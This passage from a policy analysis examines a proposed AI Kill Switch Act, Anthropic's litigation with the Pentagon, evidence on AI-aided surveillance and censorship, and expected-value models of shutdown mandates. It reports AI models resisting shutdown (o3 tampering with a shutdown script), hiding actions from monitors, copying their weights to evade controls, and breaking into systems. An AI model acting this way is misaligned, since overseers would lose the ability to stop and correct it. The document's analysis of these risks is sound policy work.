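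Lieu says the episode "proves my point" because officials had to improvise. He and Rozenshtein agree about what went wrong, but Lieu already has a bill that would give the government a new power, while Rozenshtein leaves open whether it should have one. Martijn Rasser also wants a standard process, with remedies between doing nothing and shutting a model down. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), he describes emergency export controls and closed-door pressure as blunt tools.

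On 18 June, Lieu and three other members of Congress, two of them Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The questions are also a good test of Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, and the table applies some of them to it.

| Question to Lutnick | Answer under the AI Kill Switch Act |
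|---|---|
| What standard did the department apply? | One of four kinds of incident must have occurred, though the definitions are broad |
| Which tests and evidence support the decision? | The Secretary must explain the decision to Congress, but has no deadline and need not publish any tests |
| Do other available models have the same capability? | The Secretary does not have to check |
| Did the developer have a chance to fix the problem first? | The Secretary does not have to offer one |
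| What would end the restriction, and when? | There are no criteria, and an order does not expire |
| Who decides? | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

The bill is clearly better than the June process on the first and last questions. Its most serious omission may be that it doesn't specify how an order ends. In June, Anthropic had no published condition it could show it had met, so it had to keep negotiating until officials were satisfied. A company under a Kill Switch Act order would be in much the same position.

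### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

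Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. The restrictions existed only in the contract. The company could not see how the military was using Claude and had no technical way to enforce the restrictions.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second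 implies that it is essential to it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. In March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from their systems within 180 days.

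Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, had not let the company respond first, and had misused the supply chain law. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The court also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and was discussing work with Mythos.

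On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law. It held by two votes to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At a hearing in May, the two judges in the majority, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could be reason enough. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model, so the judges' reasoning could let the Pentagon exclude almost any AI company it had fallen out with.

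The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. The California ruling went against the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

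The Pentagon's memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into Claude after the military installed it and could use it to interfere. The government later backed away from this claim, and the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access. But the AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to be able to stop its model, and it contains no exemption for copies running on military systems. If the requirement covers those copies, Anthropic would have to build the kind of access that the Pentagon had called a security risk. Congress would presumably want to exempt those copies.

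### Orders and appeals under the AI Kill Switch Act

The D.C. Circuit would also hear companies' appeals against orders under the AI Kill Switch Act. No judge would have to approve an order beforehand. Under the House bill, a company must obey an order while the Secretary reconsiders it. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the company's request counts as refused, which helps the company because officials cannot delay a court case by failing to answer.

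The company has 60 days from the order to go to court. The bill doesn't explicitly require it to ask for reconsideration first. A company that did ask would probably have to wait for the answer before suing, since federal courts usually refuse to review a decision that an agency is still reconsidering. The court could suspend an order while it considered the case, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no standard for how closely judges should examine the Secretary's evidence.

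Anthropic's case against the Pentagon shows how long a court challenge can take. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company asked the D.C. Circuit for an emergency suspension on 11 March. The court refused 28 days later, on 8 April, a longer wait than the whole June shutdown. The final ruling came 200 days after Anthropic filed its case, even though the court had agreed to expedite it. If a company earned $100 million a day from a model, 28 days offline would cost it $2.8 billion, and 200 days would cost $20 billion.

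The judges might well move faster if an order had taken a whole service offline. In April they described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and weighed it against interfering with the military during an active conflict. A shutdown would also hurt the model's customers, which would strengthen the case for suspending the order. But the government would say it was dealing with an emergency, and the April decision suggests some judges would be reluctant to dispute that.

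Where a company appeals also matters. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington over largely the same events, though under different laws. A company appealing under the AI Kill Switch Act could not choose between the two. There are good reasons to send urgent cases to one experienced court, but the outcome may then depend heavily on which three of its judges hear the case.

Congress could make these appeals more useful without weakening the power to act in an emergency. It could require the court to decide within, say, three days whether to suspend an order, and make every order expire after two weeks unless the Secretary justified a new one. A company would then have less reason to give in to demands unrelated to the incident.

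### Whether an order could reach individual users

A developer must be able to suspend anyone the Secretary considers a risk to break the law or the terms of service, even if they have not yet broken either. Companies write their own terms of service, often broadly, so the terms can prohibit many legal activities.

This part of the bill only requires the developer to be able to suspend users. The Secretary's power to order a suspension comes from a separate part, which applies only after a covered incident, so the Secretary can't order one just because somebody looks suspicious. After an incident, an emergency order may include "any of the actions" that the developer must be able to take, and suspending these users is one of them.

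Suppose an AI agent at a shipping company hides one of its actions from a monitor. That counts as a covered incident even if it does no harm. The Secretary could order the developer to suspend the shipping company's account, and perhaps the accounts of other customers whose agents work in the same way. The text doesn't require a suspended user to have had any connection with the incident, so the Secretary could try to include a campaign group on the grounds that it might use the model to break the law. However, the order has to be proportionate to the incident, and suspending the campaign group would do nothing about the shipping company's agent. A court would probably strike out that part of the order if someone challenged it.

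It is not obvious who would challenge the suspension. Only the developer can use the bill's appeal process, and a developer that had just had an incident might not want to fight the government over one customer. The campaign group could try to sue on its own, perhaps arguing that the suspension violated its freedom of speech. Legion's lawsuit could have shown how a court treats a customer in this situation, but it ended too early. The developer would have to tell the group about the order where practicable, though not why the Secretary had chosen it.

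The Secretary can also identify a "use pattern" instead of a person. This makes sense for security, because the same method of attack can appear in thousands of accounts. But the bill does not define the term, so an order might cover everyone who asks a model about a certain subject, which would come close to censorship.

Officials might be able to get users suspended without a formal order. They could send a developer a list of users they considered risky and let it decide what to do. The developer could lawfully ignore the list, but after the events of June it might choose to act on it. Limiting suspensions to users connected with the incident, and letting those users appeal, would address most of the danger from formal orders. To discourage informal requests, Congress could require the department to report every request it makes to suspend a user, including those that a company grants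 voluntarily.

### Asking a judge first

Klaassen and Frazier ask when a shutdown would be justified. Anthropic has been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, and it sets a much stricter standard than Lieu and Moran do. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's October report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

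| | Who makes the decision | What justifies it | When a judge is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Secretary of Commerce | No published standard | Only if someone sues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already happened | Afterwards, if the company appeals |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Before the government can block the model |

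Anthropic's draft would have required the government to explain to a judge in June why a jailbreak threatened a catastrophe. That would have been difficult because, by Anthropic's account, several other models could do the same things. The government may have had better, undisclosed evidence, but it would have had to show it to the judge.

The draft's standard could also be too strict. A model that hides its actions from its monitors may be very dangerous, but officials might not be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent until it is too late. The AI Kill Switch Act would let them act on the concealment alone. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. Anthropic benefits from a rule that makes its models hard to block, but after June, its worry about arbitrary orders is not just self-interest.

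Judges already approve search warrants by telephone at night, so the usual objection to asking a judge first, that it would take too long, is weaker than it sounds. American law on foreign intelligence surveillance also lets the Attorney General authorise surveillance at once in an emergency, but requires an application to a court within seven days. A shutdown law could work the same way, with an order that took effect immediately and lapsed after three days unless a judge confirmed it. The June order would then have ended on 15 June unless Commerce had persuaded a judge to extend it.

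A judge would also need some way to assess the technical evidence. Mike Litvinenko, a technology executive quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*, would give the shutdown power to a public body with technical expertise, a clear standard of evidence and court oversight. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks. It would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to find. These are sensible questions, but companies should not have final control over a scale for judging their own products. A government evaluator could answer the same questions independently.

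Commerce could avoid both the AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's standard by sending another export-control letter, unless Congress also limited that power. Requiring a judge's approval would help only if the judge was willing to question the government's account. The California court checked the Pentagon's explanation against what officials had said and done at the time, and rejected it. The majority on the Washington court was much more willing to accept the Pentagon's judgement of the risk.

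## Weighing government control against loss of control

People disagree about whether government control of AI is a greater risk than loss of control over AI. Part of the disagreement is about the word "greater", which can mean more likely, more harmful, longer lasting or sooner to arrive.

### Four meanings of "greater risk"

Franzen argues mainly from likelihood, since he considers human misuse of AI a "much higher risk" than extinction. He fears misuse by criminals and terrorists as well as by governments, so his argument only partly supports Sacks. A power to shut down models might even help stop a criminal from misusing one.

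Caplan worried more about how long a dictatorship could last than about how likely it was. In his 2008 chapter, he estimated only a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. These estimates are compatible because they concern different outcomes over very different periods. Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeovers is about how severe each would be.

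In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026), Nicholas Grossman accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but argues that apocalyptic scenarios distract people from the harm AI already does. His worst example is the bombing of an elementary school in Iran that killed over 100 children, which he blames on the US military relying too heavily on AI to choose targets. The bombing was a case of a government misusing AI, but it had little to do with authoritarian rule.

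An invented example shows how the choice of meaning can change the ranking. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, who would otherwise live another 40 years on average. There is also a 20% chance that governments use AI to oppress a billion people for 40 years, which makes each of those years half as good. The expected losses, in years of good life, are:

- extinction: 0.01 × 8 billion × 40 = 3.2 billion
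- oppression: 0.2 × 1 billion × 40 × 0.5 = 4 billion

Oppression is the greater risk on these figures, but extinction would be the greater risk if its probability were 2%. Extinction would also be a much greater risk than oppression if we counted the people who would otherwise be born later, unless the oppression lasted for many generations too.

### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence that AI helps authoritarian governments comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether unrest led Chinese police to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether the technology then reduced unrest. It combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts between security agencies and AI companies.

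When unrest in a prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It is harder to measure what the technology did to later unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police own. They used 18 weather measurements, together with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day, to predict unrest in each prefecture. They then estimated an equation of this form:

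unrest = b₁ × AI + b₂ × weather + b₃ × (weather × AI) + other factors

If b₃ is negative, weather that favours protest increases unrest less where the police have more AI. With all variables measured in standard deviations, the estimates were about 0.92 for b₂ and −0.23 for b₃, so one extra standard deviation of AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

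AI that banks, schools and hospitals had bought did not significantly reduce the effect of the weather. This makes it less likely that the result simply reflects richer or better-run local governments. But the estimate of b₃ is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.115, so the plausible range runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. Police also chose when to buy the technology, and the forces that bought the most may have become more repressive in other ways at the same time.

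Police forces that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs. This somewhat supports the argument that AI lets rulers depend on fewer people. AI companies that won a security contract in a place with recent unrest produced about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues therefore think autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, but they do not believe that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

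*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by the same researchers (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by China and 215 by the United States. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its exports of other advanced technology. American exports showed no such difference. Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair around the same time. The timing does not show that the technology caused the decline, since a ruler tightening control may both buy surveillance AI and rig elections.

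If AI greatly strengthens autocracy, governments that use a lot of AI should survive protests more often than similar governments without it, and countries that import it should become less free. The evidence on both is mixed. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies bought on average more than twice as much surveillance AI as the other countries, and researchers found no decline in the quality of elections in mature democracies that bought it from China. Courts, elections and a free press may affect whether a country stays free more than the equipment does.

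Surveillance also failed to prevent some large protests. In November 2022, people in several closely watched Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions. Police used phone data to find some of the protesters, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Bangladesh's government had bought a lot of surveillance technology before mass protests overthrew it in August 2024. The army's reluctance to fire on the crowds seems to have been decisive, which suggests that a ruler with good surveillance still needs soldiers who obey.

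All this evidence predates widespread police use of language models. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies whose users had asked ChatGPT to help plan tools for monitoring social media and tracking Uyghurs' travel. These requests show interest in such tools, but nobody seems to have measured whether the tools reduce protest.

### Political censorship in AI models

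There is stronger evidence that governments can influence what language models write. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five others 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others at most 2.8%. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

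These differences could come from the models' training text, since Chinese websites have been censored for decades. But the Chinese models also refused much more often than the others when asked in English, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Both results suggest that developers restricted their models deliberately to comply with China's rules. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was also the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect, although one model is too few to show much. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals.

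Some of the censorship happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics through the company's own service, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. Such a filter should not affect people who download the weights and run the model themselves, though they would still get any bias the developer had trained into it.

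Government influence can reach American models too. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The Chinese answer was more positive in 88% of the comparisons for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Waight, Yang and colleagues also trained an open-weight Meta model on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state, after which it gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80% of the time. Control of the press was enough to change the training data, without any official ordering an AI company to do anything.

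The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found a related pattern in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten models, most of them American, for flyers and poems criticising various governments. The models refused 34% of the requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about freer countries, even though the testers were in Australia. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all those against Donald Trump. Two models, from Google and xAI, refused nothing, so developers can avoid the problem. The board could not determine the cause, which may be training data, deliberate rules or excessive caution.

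These studies support Sacks's fear that governments will shape what AI tells people, but the influence they found did not depend on a power to stop a model.

### Estimates of the danger from losing control

The models that broke into other companies in 2026 showed that AI can escape its developer's limits, but nobody can calculate the chance of a global catastrophe from a few incidents during tests. The table gives some well-known estimates, which are based on judgement instead. Hubinger's comes from Franzen, and those of the other named people come from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The survey of researchers is from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and the last row is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

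| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | Not given |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | Not given |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Not given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom" | Not given |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5%, or 10% on one wording | Extinction or something similar | Varies |
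| Forecasting panel's experts, 2026 (median) | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 |

"Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control of society, so two people who give the same probability of doom may expect different things. Hinton says that anybody who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, agrees, but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some very well-informed people are worried, but their estimates do not establish how likely a catastrophe is.

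The 2023 survey reached well beyond the people best known for worrying about AI. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or journals, though about 85% of the people invited did not reply. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, considers the 5% figure robust because several versions of the question gave similar answers. However, the median was 10% when one version specified that extinction would result from people being unable to control AI, and 5% when another allowed for any AI-related cause, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording alone was enough to double the median.

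Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links this kind of survey to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. It reports critics' concern that speculation about the future distracts from discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to workers today. That argument is mainly about which harms are closer in time, and it could be right even if the 5% estimate is too low.

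The forecasting panel is the most useful source for comparing the two dangers because the same people considered both. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, predicted what would happen if AI progressed slowly or rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI would match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 in this case, and 10% by 2100. For slow progress, the figures were 1% and 2%.

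The panel also predicted how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. China and Russia already are. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the other eight, which include the United States, India and Germany, would join them if AI progress was rapid. This is startling because all eight scored above 7 out of 10 on the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2024 democracy index, and a country counts as authoritarian only if it scores 4 or below.

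By these experts' estimates, the political danger is nearer and more likely, while the AI catastrophe would kill far more people. However, the 10% covers more than loss of control, because an AI-related catastrophe could also come from somebody using AI as a weapon or from a government's own military systems. Democracies can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. When rapid progress was not assumed, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states to stay about the same, but this does not show how much of the 25% is due to AI.

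Both forecasts also depend on how likely rapid progress is. *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, put the average expert's estimate at 23%, although a reader objected that it had misreported the question. The estimate predates the progress and incidents of 2026, so the experts might well give a higher one now.

### What the public thinks

In a September 2026 Politico poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would "someday destroy humanity", and half thought development should pause. In another poll that month, by Blue Rose Research, 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Franzen notes that Blue Rose is aligned with the Democrats and that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, had criticised its earlier AI polling for leading questions.

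Polls like these measure public concern, which matters for whether Congress acts. They can't show how likely extinction is, and the words "someday" and "eventually" set no time limit. Their timing also matters, because both came out after a summer of break-ins, and the Blue Rose results are dated 9 September, a day after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

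The forecasting panel got a different result when it asked a more specific question, how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median member of the public gave this a 35% chance, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. Many people may fear extinction in the abstract but expect fewer serious accidents than the experts do, or the summer's events may have changed their minds.

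Neither September question was about governments misusing AI, or about who should be able to order a shutdown.

### Why the ranking does not settle the policy

People who agree on which danger is greater can still disagree about a shutdown law, because the case for the law depends on how much it would change each danger. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a runaway AI system that would do 100 units of harm. If it happens, there is a 30% chance that the mandated switch stops it when nothing else would have. The expected benefit per year is:

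0.01 × 0.30 × 100 = 0.3

The mandate also has costs. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker hijacks the switch and does 5 units of harm. The mandate also adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance that a government abuses its power over AI, which would do 100 units of harm. The expected cost is:

0.02 × 5 + 0.005 × 100 = 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6

This mandate does more harm than good. If requiring a court's approval reduced the added chance of abuse to 0.1 percentage points, the harm would fall to 0.2 and the mandate would be worth having. The table shows the effect of changing one or two inputs at a time.

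| Change to the original example | Benefit | Cost | Is the mandate worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.6 | No |
| Court approval cuts the added abuse to 0.1 points | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |
| The same, but the delay halves the switch's chance of success | 0.15 | 0.2 | No |
| Nobody can hijack the switch | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| A hijack does 20 units of harm | 0.3 | 0.9 | No |
| A runaway system is three times as likely | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes |

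Even if the switch were perfectly secure, the original mandate would not be worth having, because most of its expected harm comes from political abuse. With the other numbers unchanged, it would be worth having only if it raised the chance of abuse by less than 0.2 percentage points. People who agree that the switch is secure could therefore still disagree about the law because they estimate the chance of abuse differently.

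Whether a mandate is worthwhile depends on how much it changes each danger, not on which danger is larger. Suppose the chance of authoritarian abuse is already 3% a year, three times the chance of a runaway system. The government is then the greater danger, but the court-approved mandate would still be worthwhile because it would raise the chance of abuse only to 3.1%. If the existing chance of abuse were only 0.2%, AI would be the greater danger, but a mandate that added 0.5 percentage points would still be a mistake. A law that replaced improvised powers such as the June export order might reduce the chance of abuse, though the AI Kill Switch Act would not replace them.

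The 1% chance of a runaway system is also high compared with the experts' forecasts. A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over about 75 years, is 0.14% a year. At that rate the benefit falls to about 0.04, which is less than the expected harm from even the court-approved mandate. But the forecast covers only disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity, and a switch might also stop smaller, more frequent ones. The danger might also be concentrated in a few years when AI is improving quickly.

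### Whether a switch would work on a system that resists

The 30% in the example combines several things that all have to go right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone notices the runaway system, a 70% chance that the order comes in time, a 60% chance that the system has not yet copied itself elsewhere, and a 90% chance that the switch then works:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30

A flawless switch would raise the result only to 34%. If the system hid its behaviour so well that the chance of anyone noticing was 20%, the result would be under 8%. Supporters tend to imagine a system that people have noticed and can still reach, while sceptics tend to imagine one that has hidden or spread.

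Experiments have tested only the easier parts of this. In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7. But the script was on a machine that the model could control, whereas a provider can cut off a hosted model from outside without the model's cooperation.

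A more capable model might also get around the provider's controls, for example by copying its own weights to other people's servers and running there. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. A shutdown switch is therefore more likely to work today, when it is less needed. Its later value depends on whether monitoring and containment improve as fast as the models.

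### Whether safeguards would survive a hostile government

Court approval makes the mandate worthwhile in the example because it removes four-fifths of the added abuse. This reduction assumes that the government obeys judges and tells them the truth. Suppose half of the original 0.5 points comes from possible future governments that would do neither. Court approval could not reduce the added abuse below 0.25 points, so the mandate's total harm would be at least 0.35 points, again more than its benefit.

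Court approval can fail as a safeguard even when nobody openly defies it. Between 2017 and 2022, Polish authorities used Pegasus spyware on almost 600 people, including opposition politicians. Courts had approved the surveillance in most cases, but according to the government that took office in 2023, the judges did not know how powerful the software was. An election did more than the courts to expose the abuse. A judge who had to approve an AI shutdown could be similarly uninformed if all the technical evidence came from the department seeking the order.

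Supporters can reply that a lawless government would not need a shutdown act, because it could send police to the data centre. This is a good reply if the company holds the switch, since the act then gives such a government little that it could not take by force. It is much weaker if the government holds a key that bypasses the company's staff. Someone who expects a hostile government in the future should therefore worry more about what the law makes companies build than about the conditions for using it, because a later government can ignore the conditions and keep the equipment.

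### Whether companies are safer hands

Rejecting the mandate would leave the decision to stop a model with its developer. How safe this is depends partly on whether the developer would act against its own commercial interest, which is untested. The 30% estimate of the mandate's chance of making a difference is far too high if companies would nearly always stop in time, but it might be too low if competition would keep them from stopping.

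Companies also have political influence. The Oversight Board's results suggest that American developers can restrict criticism of foreign rulers without meaning to, and users may not find out. But rival models behaved differently in the same test, so users could switch to another one.

Governments can still control AI through the companies that run it. China censors AI mostly by making private companies do it, and it audits them and penalizes those that fail. A company protects its users from the government only if it can refuse a demand and stay in business. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and could challenge its punishment in court, with mixed results. By contrast, a Chinese developer that refused to censor its model could lose permission to offer it. Leaving control with companies is therefore safest where courts already restrain the government, which is also where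 a shutdown law is least likely to lead to abuse.
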